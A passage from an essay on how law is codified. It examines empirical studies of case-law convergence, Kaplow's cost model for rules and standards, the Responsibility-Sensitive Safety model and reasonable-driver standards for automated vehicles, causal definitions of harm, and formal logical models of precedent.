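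Niblett and colleagues chose construction because the industry is similar across the United States and its technology changed little between 1970 and 2005. The parties to construction disputes also nearly always have a contract or could have made one, so they can decide for themselves who should bear a financial loss. The researchers therefore thought that refusing tort claims for such losses was probably efficient, and that the efficient answer should not differ between states or decades. They searched a legal database for state appellate decisions from those years and kept the 461 that were relevant.

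Niblett and colleagues considered two versions of the efficient rule, a strict one with no exceptions and one with only the exceptions that most states recognise, such as for fraud or for damage to other property. They called the remaining exceptions idiosyncratic, meaning that courts elsewhere had rejected them in similar cases. Colorado's courts, for example, let homeowners sue builders in tort for financial loss, while courts in neighbouring Utah did not.

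| What the court did | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Decisions with a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the economic loss rule | 290 | 62.9% | 34 (11.7%) |
| Used a generally recognised exception | 114 | 24.7% | 10 (8.8%) |
| Used an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12.4% | 11 (19.3%) |

Courts thus used some exception in 171 cases. Judges dissented from the idiosyncratic decisions about twice as often as from decisions that used recognised exceptions. This is evidence against the defence that judges made the idiosyncratic decisions because they knew relevant facts that the researchers could not see. If that were so, other judges on the same court should have found those decisions no more controversial than others.

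Courts used exceptions less often during the 1970s and 1980s, reached a low point in the early 1990s, and then used them more. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about a tenth of decisions by the mid-1990s before they too became more common. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged on the economic loss rule with its recognised exceptions. They found nothing in the economics of construction to explain why courts then moved away from it.

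They tested several explanations for the pattern:

- Plaintiffs learned to bring different claims. They alleged negligence less often and fraud more often, which helps to explain the growth in recognised exceptions. But the idiosyncratic exceptions that spread after 1995 were mostly ones that other courts had already considered and rejected.
- Judges may have sympathised with weaker parties. They used idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6 per cent of cases in which a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, against 7.4 per cent when both sides were strong. But the rate was also 17.6 per cent when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, which sympathy does not explain, although there were only 34 such cases.
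- Some courts had little practice. States with more cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less, and courts used them more in a state's first ten decisions than in later ones. Yet about three quarters of the idiosyncratic decisions since 1997 came from states with at least ten cases.

The US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case in 1986. Its decision did not bind state courts on this subject, and Niblett and colleagues found that it did not speed up convergence. States differed widely in how often their courts used exceptions to the rule. New York's courts used them in 16 per cent of cases and California's in 53 per cent. Neither the judges' ideology nor the way states chose their judges explained these differences.

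Two of the three researchers had worked on the more optimistic theories, which makes their negative result easier to believe. But they studied only one doctrine, which they chose partly because lawyers disagree about where contract should end and tort begin, and courts may converge faster on less contested questions. They also reduced each opinion to a few variables and recorded only the main exception the court used. Their search found only cases that mentioned economic loss. Many early construction decisions did not mention it, so the early figures probably understate how often plaintiffs succeeded.

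The evidence for the final rise in idiosyncratic exceptions is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. It rests on part of a group of 57 decisions, and the trend from 1995 to 2005 has a t-statistic of 1.83. If nothing had changed, a trend at least that strong, in either direction, would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Choosing the starting year after seeing where the curve turns also makes the trend look stronger. There is better evidence that states differed and that the law did not clearly settle. But courts followed the economic loss rule with its recognised exceptions in 88 per cent of cases, so a builder's lawyer could predict most outcomes.

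A decade later, Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, called the rule the most important recent development in American tort law and also the most confusing. The phrase "economic loss rule" had appeared in fewer than thirty American cases before 1985 and in more than five thousand since. Every state had accepted a narrow version, under which the buyer of a toaster that fails to toast cannot sue the maker in tort for that failure alone. Courts disagreed about how much further the rule went, and some had stated it so broadly that they had to keep adding exceptions.

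So whether the law converged depends on how much of it one includes. After decades of decisions, some of the people who knew this case law best thought that it needed a written rule. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of a new American Law Institute restatement on the subject, wanted to end the confusion with a more limited rule, which would bar claims for negligence in negotiating or performing a contract. Restatements are unofficial summaries of case law that courts may adopt if they find them persuasive.

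### How long courts kept contributory negligence

Contributory negligence, the doctrine under which Nga Li recovered nothing at trial, is a better test of how quickly case law improves, because by the 1970s nearly everyone agreed that it was a bad rule. When the Supreme Court of California abandoned it in March 1975, 25 states had already done so by statute, but only Florida had recently done so by court decision. Georgia is hard to classify because its courts had developed their own system more than a century earlier from two statutes, one of which concerned only railways.

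Courts had earlier opportunities to replace contributory negligence with comparative negligence. Schwartz (1976), in *Judicial Adoption of Comparative Negligence*, lists seven states where courts had declined to do so, beginning with Minnesota in 1938. Some of the judges agreed that the old rule was outdated, but they usually said that such a pervasive change was a matter for the legislature and that insurers might have relied on the rule. In 1971 North Dakota's highest court pointed to the difficulty of choosing among several versions of comparative negligence, since a court would have to adopt one of them whole.

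This history fits poorly with the theory that litigation weeds out bad rules. Contributory negligence came up in court constantly for more than 160 years, but it survived because judges hardly ever replaced it (p_I in Miceli's formula was close to zero). Judges had softened the doctrine with exceptions, and juries often ignored it and reduced the damages instead. Each adjustment helped some victims, but may also have made abolishing the doctrine less urgent. Schwartz notes that juries still applied it often enough to leave other victims with nothing.

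The legislatures were also slow. Mississippi passed a general statute in 1910 and Wisconsin in 1931, but most of the 25 states acted only between 1969 and 1974. Courts then began to catch up. In 1992, when Tennessee's highest court adopted comparative negligence in McIntyre v. Balentine, it counted 34 states that had done so by statute and 11 by judicial decision. From the California decision through the Tennessee one, nine more legislatures and eleven courts, including California's and Tennessee's, made the change. The Illinois court, which had refused in 1968, was among them, changing its mind in 1981.

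Legislation had made the courts' task easier, because judges who could not decide how to replace contributory negligence could now look at how statutes worked in other states. Schwartz argued that they were entitled to do this, and noted that the US Supreme Court had looked to statutes in 1970 when it created a right to sue over deaths at sea.

The economist Friedrich Hayek had described this kind of problem in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). He admired case law because it develops through many decisions that no single person plans, and so draws on more knowledge than any legislator has. But he conceded that it can reach an impasse and fail to correct itself quickly enough, and he compared its development in some respects to a one-way street. A judge is supposed to protect the expectations that earlier decisions created. If she reverses a line of cases, her ruling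 normally applies to people who acted while the old law was in force, whereas a legislature can make a new rule that applies only in future. Hayek also thought that judges from one social class might develop the law in that class's favour, and that legislation might have to correct this too.

The history of comparative negligence supports most of what Hayek said. Courts kept the older rule of contributory negligence for a long time, and statutes did much to replace it. But several courts then replaced it without a statute in their own state, and legislatures can also fail to act. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia had not made the change by 1992. In 2013 Maryland's highest court heard the case of a football coach hurt while hanging from the crossbar of a goal. A jury had found both him and the football association negligent, so under contributory negligence he received nothing.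 The court kept the rule and left any change to the legislature, which had repeatedly rejected bills to abolish it.

### Comparing whole countries

Economists have also compared countries whose legal systems descend from English common law with those that took their law from France, Germany or Scandinavia. *Law and Finance* (1998), by Rafael La Porta, Andrei Shleifer and two colleagues, compared how 49 countries protected shareholders and lenders. Common-law countries generally protected them best and countries with French-derived law worst. Because many colonies received their legal systems by conquest, the researchers could argue that the law had affected the economy and not the other way round.

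In 2003, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared two explanations for why legal origins might matter. One was the state's power over courts, and the other was adaptability, or how easily law adjusts to new commercial conditions. They measured adaptability partly by whether judges could treat earlier decisions as a source of law and whether they had to base their judgments on statutes. Financial markets tended to be more developed where the law appeared more adaptable, and adaptability explained the differences in development better than the state's power did.

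Later work weakened the case considerably. Holger Spamann rechecked the index of shareholder protection against the countries' laws and corrected the scores of 33 out of 46 countries. After his corrections, common-law countries no longer scored higher. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that in 1913 France had a larger stock market than the United States, relative to the size of its economy, although both countries had the same legal origins as they do now. Daniel Klerman and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a colony's legal system from those of its colonisers' other policies, and found that the other policies explained economic growth better.

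French accident law also casts doubt on the measure of adaptability. French judges created a system of liability without fault from one phrase in article 1384, even though article 5 of the French code forbids them to lay down general rules and the Cour de cassation always cites a statute for its decisions. A researcher who relied on these formal features would underestimate how much French judges could do. Most of this research also concerns finance, so we could learn little from it about standards of care even if its results were secure.

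### When a rule is worth writing

If neither courts nor legislatures reliably improve the law, a lawmaker can still ask how much of it to settle in advance. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, approaches this as a question of cost. Lawmakers do the extra work of writing a rule only once, but people save something every time they apply it instead of working out what a standard requires. Kaplow argues in words, but his comparison can be written as a formula. If F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving per application and n is the number of applications, the rule is cheaper when

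n > F / s.

Suppose a detailed rule on wet floors would cost a safety agency $600,000 more to write than a standard of "reasonable care", but would save $200 in advice and argument each time a shop trains its staff or a court decides a claim. The agency should write the rule if people will apply it more than 3,000 times, which they probably will in a state with thousands of shops. A standard would be cheaper for spills of a rare chemical that only forty laboratories use.

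Applications include every time someone follows the rule, not only lawsuits, so a rule that thousands of shops read and obey may save a great deal even if hardly anyone goes to court. A rule may also improve behaviour, because people who know what the law requires are more likely to do it, and s should include that benefit. Kaplow also argues that standards are not always better suited to complicated facts. A court can in principle consider everything, but nobody pays for several expert studies in an ordinary negligence case. Tax codes and many safety regulations make finer distinctions than a jury would.

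Kaplow regards a precedent as a standard that a court has partly turned into a rule, and he asks why anyone should wait for one. Somebody has to do most of the work of formulating the rule anyway, and until then people lack its guidance. Waiting makes sense if useful information arrives in the meantime, but he thinks many courts announce precedents knowing little more than they could have known at the start. One lawsuit adds a single data point, and commissioning a study may be a better way to learn. This is a serious challenge to Hayek's view of case law, at least where a study can find the missing facts, such as how often people slip on wet tiles. A study cannot settle questions that require a choice, such as the one about Hart's toy car in the park.

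The simple formula assumes that the rule stays correct. Suppose people apply it r times a year, and it suits conditions for T years before something changes, such as the arrival of cleaning robots. The legislature then takes another D years to amend it. During that delay, each application still saves s but also causes a loss e, from pointless precautions or avoidable accidents. The total number of applications is n = r(T + D), and the rule is cheaper than the standard only if

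n > (F + r e D) / s.

Suppose r is 1,000, T is eight years and e is $500, with F and s as before. If the legislature takes two years to amend the rule, people apply it 10,000 times, which is above the threshold of 8,000, so the rule was still worth writing. If the amendment takes four years, people apply it 12,000 times, which is below the threshold of 13,000, so the standard would have been cheaper. The break-even delay is three years and four months. The European Union took longer than that to amend its definition of a product, and India took longer than that to amend its maximum sentence for causing death by negligence.

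This version is unfair to rules in one respect, because it assumes that courts applying a standard adjust immediately when conditions change. The history of contributory negligence suggests that they may adjust decades late. If so, only a rule's additional delay should count against it. Kaplow points out that lawmakers often revise detailed rules, as in tax and environmental law, and he doubts that such law changes more slowly than negligence law does.

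A specification for cleaning robots would have an unusually large r. A chain with a thousand robots might apply its definition of a wet floor a million times a day, so even a tiny saving per application would soon add up to more than the cost of writing the definition. But if the definition became outdated, the robots would repeat the error just as often until somebody changed the definition.

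## Writing a standard of care as a formula

Driving is the field in which engineers have come closest to writing a negligence standard as mathematics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, as a formal interpretation of the duty of care. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They accept that careful driving depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify. But engineers have to define careful driving for a car's software before the car sets off.

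They wanted a proof because they thought road testing could never supply enough evidence. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that society will probably expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require starting again.

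Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to prove that a car will never cause a crash. This is weaker than proving that it will never be in one, which is impossible because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, can be hit whatever it does. They looked for an interpretation of the duty of care that matches how people understand the law, lets the car drive normally without blocking traffic, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.

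### The safe distance

The best-known formula in RSS comes from the rule that a driver should not hit someone from behind. If a car travelling at speed v_r follows another travelling at v_f, the gap between them must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it must brake at a rate of at least b_min. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max.

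The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it begins to brake, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car also moves forward while braking.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, the gap in metres is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83. If it must brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 82.7 and the gap to about 42.

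When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what the model calls a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. The front car also has a duty not to brake harder than b_max while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that a car following these rules never hits the one in front uses induction over time. The rear car starts with a safe gap, so the gap must become unsafe before any collision. The formula leaves just enough room for a proper response that begins at the first unsafe moment. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same reasoning then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this part of the model with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical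 argument.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that if everyone follows them, nobody collides. A driver who breaks them is responsible for any resulting accident. One extension, which resembles the old doctrine of last clear chance, requires a car to avoid an accident when another driver is behaving improperly, if it can do so without causing a different one.

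These proofs assume that the front car does not brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. They also assume that the rear car's brakes deliver b_min, which they may not do on ice, and that the sensors and software work, a problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat separately.

Even within the model, some accidents have no clear culprit. Suppose an automated car follows a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stationary car that it had blocked from view. The automated car hits the stationary one. The automated car was entitled to assume that the van was keeping its own distance, so it is not responsible, and the van was not in the collision. A court would have less difficulty assigning responsibility, because a careless driver can be liable for a crash without touching anyone.

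### What the numbers decide

The formula does not determine how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake. The table shows the effect of different assumptions about this braking, with both cars at 30 m/s and the other values as before. The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Least braking required of the rear car | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
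|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 | 1,220 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 | 2,310 |
| 9 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48 m | 1.6 | 2,040 |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 6 m/s² | 98 m | 3.3 | 1,050 |

Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on fast roads to leave a gap of at least two seconds, which is 60 metres at this speed. The formula produces that gap if the rear car must brake at about 4.9 m/s². It also produces the other gaps in the table, and the proof is valid for all of them. A larger gap protects people against harder braking but uses more road space. Whoever sets the parameters therefore has to weigh precaution against risk, as in the Hand formula, and the reasons for their choice do not appear in the result.

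Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other. They also allow different values for human drivers and machines, and for wet or icy roads.

The regulator's choice of b_max can reverse the blame for a crash. Suppose a child runs into the road and a driver brakes at 9 m/s². An automated car is following 42 metres behind, as the second row of the table allows. It makes a proper response, but in the worst case it still hits the car in front at about 31 km/h. With b_max set at 8, the automated car obeyed every rule, and the driver broke one by braking harder than that for the child. If the regulator had chosen 9, the minimum gap would have been 48 metres and the automated car would have been responsible for following too closely.

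This is Carter's objection in numerical form. The rule against braking harder than b_max is meant to stop drivers from surprising those behind them for no good reason, yet it also covers the driver who braked for the child. A judge would ask why she braked, but the formula has no term for her reason.

Some of the model's content also comes from ordinary driving habits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring every car to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden by the one ahead. At a braking rate of 10 m/s², this would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s. They rejected the idea because motorway drivers commonly follow much more closely. Their choice may be sensible for a car sharing the road with those drivers, but, as in the tugboat case, common practice does not prove reasonable care.

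The need for a proof also affected which rules were included. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a rule that would make a car speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but this could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles at once, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof, so they left the rule out. They kept a general duty to take evasive action, but only where it does not contradict the other rules.

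RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) identifies the line between them as a social judgement that depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper restates these permissions and obligations in a formal logic so that people can work out their consequences. This helps them find contradictions, but it cannot establish whether a society ought to accept a gap of 42 metres.

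### The reasonable human driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, would keep the existing standard and apply it to machines. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". Under their test in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court or jury could find a computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than people would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. They would hold the manufacturer responsible.

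*Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that lawyers use "negligence" for states such as carelessness and inattention, which only a human mind can have. The legal standard avoids this difficulty by comparing the machine's behaviour with a person's, so no one has to ask about the machine's state of mind.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a good average record should not excuse carelessness in a particular case. A person who has driven perfectly for forty years is still liable if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. They would treat a computer driver the same way, even if it had halved road deaths.

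They also distinguish between being safe and being blameless. In one of their hypothetical examples, other drivers keep rear-ending a fleet of robotaxis. The drivers behind are always blamed, yet the fleet has twice as many of these crashes as human drivers would. One possible cause is "phantom braking", in which an automated car brakes hard for no reason visible to drivers behind it.

Koopman and Widen do not direct this example at RSS, but it exposes a weakness in RSS's basic rule on following distance. Under this rule, a front car may brake at any rate up to b_max, with or without a reason, and the car behind is responsible if it hits the front car. A robotaxi could therefore follow the rule and still create a nuisance that a reasonable driver would not. Koopman and Widen want safety figures to include all crashes, whoever was to blame.

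An obvious drawback of their test is that nobody can put "reasonable" into a proof. Mobileye argues for formal definitions in an editorial, *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. After a crash between human drivers, people have to interpret what happened from imperfect information. A machine has accurate information about its surroundings and knows its own reaction time and braking power, so in Mobileye's view engineers can define safe driving in advance and program the car to comply. This is a good argument for fixing the parameters that describe the car, but a weaker one for fixing b_max, which describes what other people might do and how much of it the car should allow for.

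Critics of the human benchmark object instead that it demands too little. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that human driving killed more than 40,000 people in 2023. It proposes that automated vehicles should be ten times safer than human drivers overall, and no less safe in any setting they were designed for. The second condition sensibly guards against a good average hiding dangerous performance in one neighbourhood. But the death toll includes people killed by drunk and distracted drivers, and those drivers do not meet the standard the newsletter is criticising.

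A numerical target is also hard to test. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles. A fleet ten times safer would have one per 740 million miles. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles without a death, and its manufacturer would have changed the software many times by then.

As a compromise, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its cars with a mathematical model of a driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the road. This turns part of the reasonable driver standard into something engineers can calculate. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* illustrates the model's limitation with a crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off. For Koopman, the important question is whether the car was driving cautiously enough for those surroundings. Comparing reaction times does not answer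 this, because a careful driver would probably have slowed down before there was anything to react to.

### Standards and statutes

Regulators have so far adopted terms from both sides without setting numerical values. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must at least consider, such as how hard a car in front might brake. It does not prescribe values for them, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and leave very different gaps to the car in front.

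Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a version of the reasonable-driver standard to self-driving vehicles. Before a vehicle may operate on public roads without a human monitoring it, the transport secretary must decide that it can drive itself safely and legally. The secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim at a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this standard as the benchmark the law already uses to assess human drivers.

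The government published a draft of the statement in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft proposes a standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Officials argue that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that requiring one would delay the safety benefits. They consider careful and competent driving better than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

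Under the draft's ten principles, vehicles should, for instance, predict hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions while keeping "safe margins", and behave in ways that others can understand. No principle gives a distance or a braking rate. The consultation also rejects a numerical target for collisions, because early deployments would be too small to test it and the results would come only after the secretary had authorised the vehicles.

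Members of the public in government workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would be compared with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Testers could imagine such a driver, but would still have no numerical threshold. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

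The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drafted an international regulation with nearly the same test. As of June 2026 it had not yet been adopted, and British officials expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries approved it.

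The British scheme resembles a general clause, except that a minister applies it instead of a judge. A manufacturer could submit an RSS proof as evidence that its cars keep safe margins, and officials would have to decide whether the proof's parameters match those of a careful and competent driver. The formula and the open standard can therefore work together, as long as someone examines the parameters. The secretary must also report each year on how the authorised vehicles have performed, which gives officials a regular occasion to reconsider.

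### Defining harm in general

RSS can avoid defining harm because almost everyone agrees that a collision is bad. An AI system that gives medical advice or manages a power grid has no equivalent event to avoid, so its designers may need a general definition of harm. Two groups proposed such definitions in 2022, both using causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some variables depend on others. These models can be used to calculate what would have happened if an action had been different.

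Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare what happened to a person with a default level of wellbeing, d. Let u(o) be how good outcome o is for her. Doing x harms her if it leads to an outcome o for which

u(o) < d,

and if there is some alternative action x′ and better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. In words, the action must leave her below the default, and it must be the cause of her getting a worse outcome instead of a better one.

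Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare the action with a default action, ā. If someone did a in circumstances x and the result was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

U measures how good an outcome is, and the sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each outcome adds the amount by which it would have been better than the actual one, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been worse add zero, so a person's benefit from avoiding them cannot cancel the harm.

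A medical example shows why this differs from comparing averages. Suppose half of patients with a disease recover without treatment. One drug cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The recovery rates are the same, but if the default is no treatment, the first drug harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10 per cent of the total.

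Both definitions need someone to choose a default, and the choice can determine whether there was any harm at all. Suppose a cyclist has fallen and is lying injured beside the road, and an automated car passes her without calling an ambulance. Twenty minutes later another driver calls one, and she recovers to 60 on a health scale of 0 to 100. A prompt call would have brought her to 90.

Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, whether the car harmed her depends on the default, d. If d is the health of an injured person who gets prompt help, it is 90, and the car harmed her because driving on rather than calling caused her to end at 60 rather than 90. If d is the health she would have had with no car there, it is 60, and the car did not harm her because she did not fall below it. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero if the default action is driving on, and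 90 − 60, or 30, if it is calling an ambulance. That 30 would fall to 24 if a prompt call had only an 80 per cent chance of helping and would otherwise have made no difference.

Legal systems also differ on this case. English law generally does not require a stranger to rescue anyone, while French and German criminal law require people to help in an emergency. A proof that the car never harms a cyclist could therefore rely on a default that fits English law and be of no use in France. In the rotten tree case, German courts had faced a similar question about failing to act.

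Agreeing on a default would not remove every difference between the definitions. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and a second car close behind would have hit her just as hard if the first had missed. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero, because she would have been no better off if the first car had missed. Beckers and colleagues use an account of causation that can hold fixed the fact that the second car did not hit her, so on their definition the first car caused the injury and harmed her. Most people would probably prefer the second answer, so an engineer who chose the first formula could get a valid proof that does not match what most people mean by harm.

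Until someone chooses the default, it leaves the standard open, as a general clause does. Once the calculation begins, a default utility of 60 is as fixed as the two-year maximum in the Indian Penal Code. A German judge applying "good morals" can consider the facts of the case and explain her choice, and a constitutional court can correct it. The engineer who enters the default need not give reasons or even notice that there was a choice.

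### Harm in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues, one of whom is Halpern, cite his work with Beckers and Chockler among the proposals that might make harm precise. They also mention a more modest approach, which is to define harm separately for each context. RSS is a good example of what this can achieve, since it covers only harm in traffic but gives engineers something they can prove.

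Their framework also allows for cases where nobody can define the bad behaviour formally. A developer may then estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the estimate becomes more reliable with more computing power. This is a useful concession, but it is unclear what the estimate measures if no one has said what harm is.

Other engineers had already doubted that specifications could keep up with open environments. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they specify. They attribute it partly to environments that are too varied to describe completely and that change after the design is finished. They add that machines are taking over decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement, which designers cannot fully specify. With emergency braking, for example, one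 can try to prove that the system always keeps a car within a known set of safe states, but someone has to identify that set first.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, and colleagues instead proposed an AI system with no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely another system's planned action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. This is closer to a standard than to a rule, because much of the judgement would be made only when a case arose. Unlike a court, the system would decide before anyone was hurt. But people would still have to choose the threshold and trust the system to identify harm correctly in situations nobody had tested.

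### Which problems of codes remain

A formula solves some of the codifiers' problems. Prussia's drafters could not check thousands of sections against one another, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could prove that a car's duties towards different vehicles never conflict. A numerical threshold such as "at least 4 m/s²" leaves lawyers little room to argue about meaning, so Carter's disputes about words largely disappear, although disputes about what the sensors recorded may replace them. Sympathy for one of the parties also cannot influence the calculation.

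The manufacturer receives a level of notice that Bentham would have approved of, but other people receive less. The driver who brakes for a child does not know that the limit is 8 m/s², and even if she did, she could not measure her braking. Thibaut's complaint about access therefore applies again, because the law would be clear only to those with the right instruments.

Savigny's doubt about competence is much more serious for harm in general than for driving. Engineers understand braking well enough to deduce a safe distance from a few leading principles of the kind he wanted. The two definitions of harm give different answers about a pedestrian hit by the first of two cars, which suggests that nobody has yet found such principles for harm.

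Changing a number in RSS is fairly easy. The proof of the safe distance holds for a range of parameters, so a regulator could raise b_max from 8 to 9 without a new proof and would only have to check that each car keeps the larger gap. Adding an exception for drivers who brake to save a child would be harder, because someone would have to define a good reason for braking and then rewrite the rule and the proof.

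## Precedent as a formal constraint

A court doesn't have to rewrite a rule to excuse a driver who braked to save a child. It decides her case, gives a reason, and leaves later courts to work out how broadly the decision applies. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built mathematical models of this process. These models let a computer check whether a new decision is consistent with earlier ones, even though nobody has written a complete definition of negligence.

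The formal models of precedent grew out of HYPO and CATO, two programs that represented legal disputes as lists of features favouring one side or the other. The philosopher John Horty gives the fullest account in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), which uses this representation to build a theory of how precedents constrain courts.

### Describing a case by its factors

Researchers use the term "factor" for a legally relevant fact that favours one side. Five factors are enough for a simple law on slips in shops. Three favour the customer: the injury was foreseeable, a cheap precaution would have prevented it, and the victim was a child. Two favour the shop: it had given a warning, and its staff were dealing with an emergency.

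The factors present in a dispute make up its fact situation. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side, and the outcome is the side that wins. A decided case consists of a fact situation X, the court's reason R and an outcome s. A case base is a set of decided cases.

Suppose an adult slips on a puddle in a grocery. Anyone could have foreseen the injury, and an assistant could have mopped the floor in a minute, but a notice on the door had warned customers that the floor might be slippery. The court orders the shop to pay, because the injury was foreseeable and the precaution was cheap. In the model, this case is

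X = {foreseeable injury, cheap precaution, warning}

R = {foreseeable injury, cheap precaution}

s = customer.

### The result model

Horty's simpler model, the result model, uses only the precedent's facts and outcome. A later court must reach the same outcome if its case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. A case is at least as strong if it has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no new factor favouring the loser. The table applies this test to four later accidents.

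| Later accident | Factors for the customer | Factors for the shop | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is a child | Foreseeable injury, cheap precaution, child | Warning | Shop pays |
| There was no notice on the door | Foreseeable injury, cheap precaution | None | Shop pays |
| Staff were helping a customer who had collapsed | Foreseeable injury, cheap precaution | Warning, emergency | Either outcome |
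| Drying the floor would have meant closing the shop | Foreseeable injury | Warning | Either outcome |

The child's case is stronger than the adult's, so the precedent binds the court. In the emergency case, the shop has a factor in its favor that the first court did not consider. The later court may distinguish the precedent, or it may still decide that the shop should pay.

This comparison does not weigh one factor against another. If a child slips during an emergency, each side gains a factor, so in the model the new case is neither stronger nor weaker than the old one. A judge might think that the child obviously matters more, but the precedent does not require that conclusion.

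### The reason model

The result model ignores the court's explanation, which can make a precedent too narrow. Suppose the first victim had been a child, and the court had still relied only on the foreseeable injury and the cheap precaution. Under the result model, a shop could distinguish the precedent whenever the next victim was an adult, even though the court had explained that a warning does not outweigh those factors, whoever the victim is.

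Horty's reason model, which develops a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, takes the explanation into account. It treats each decision as a ranking of reasons. If a court decides facts X because of reason R, it ranks a reason V for the winner above a reason U for the loser whenever

U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

A decision ranks the court's reason, alone or with further factors for the same side, above any combination of the losing side's factors that was present in the case. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank one set of factors above another and also rank the second above the first. A later court may decide a new case in any way that keeps the case base consistent.

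There is a simple test for this. Two decisions for opposite sides conflict if each court's reason was present in the other court's facts:

R₁ ⊆ X₂ and R₂ ⊆ X₁.

If a court ruled for the shop in the child's case, its only possible reason would be the warning. The first case also had a warning, and the first court's reason is present in the child's case, so the decisions would conflict. In the emergency case, the court can rule for the shop because of the emergency, which was absent from the first case, but not because of the warning alone. The reason model can thus restrict a court's reasoning even when it leaves the outcome open.

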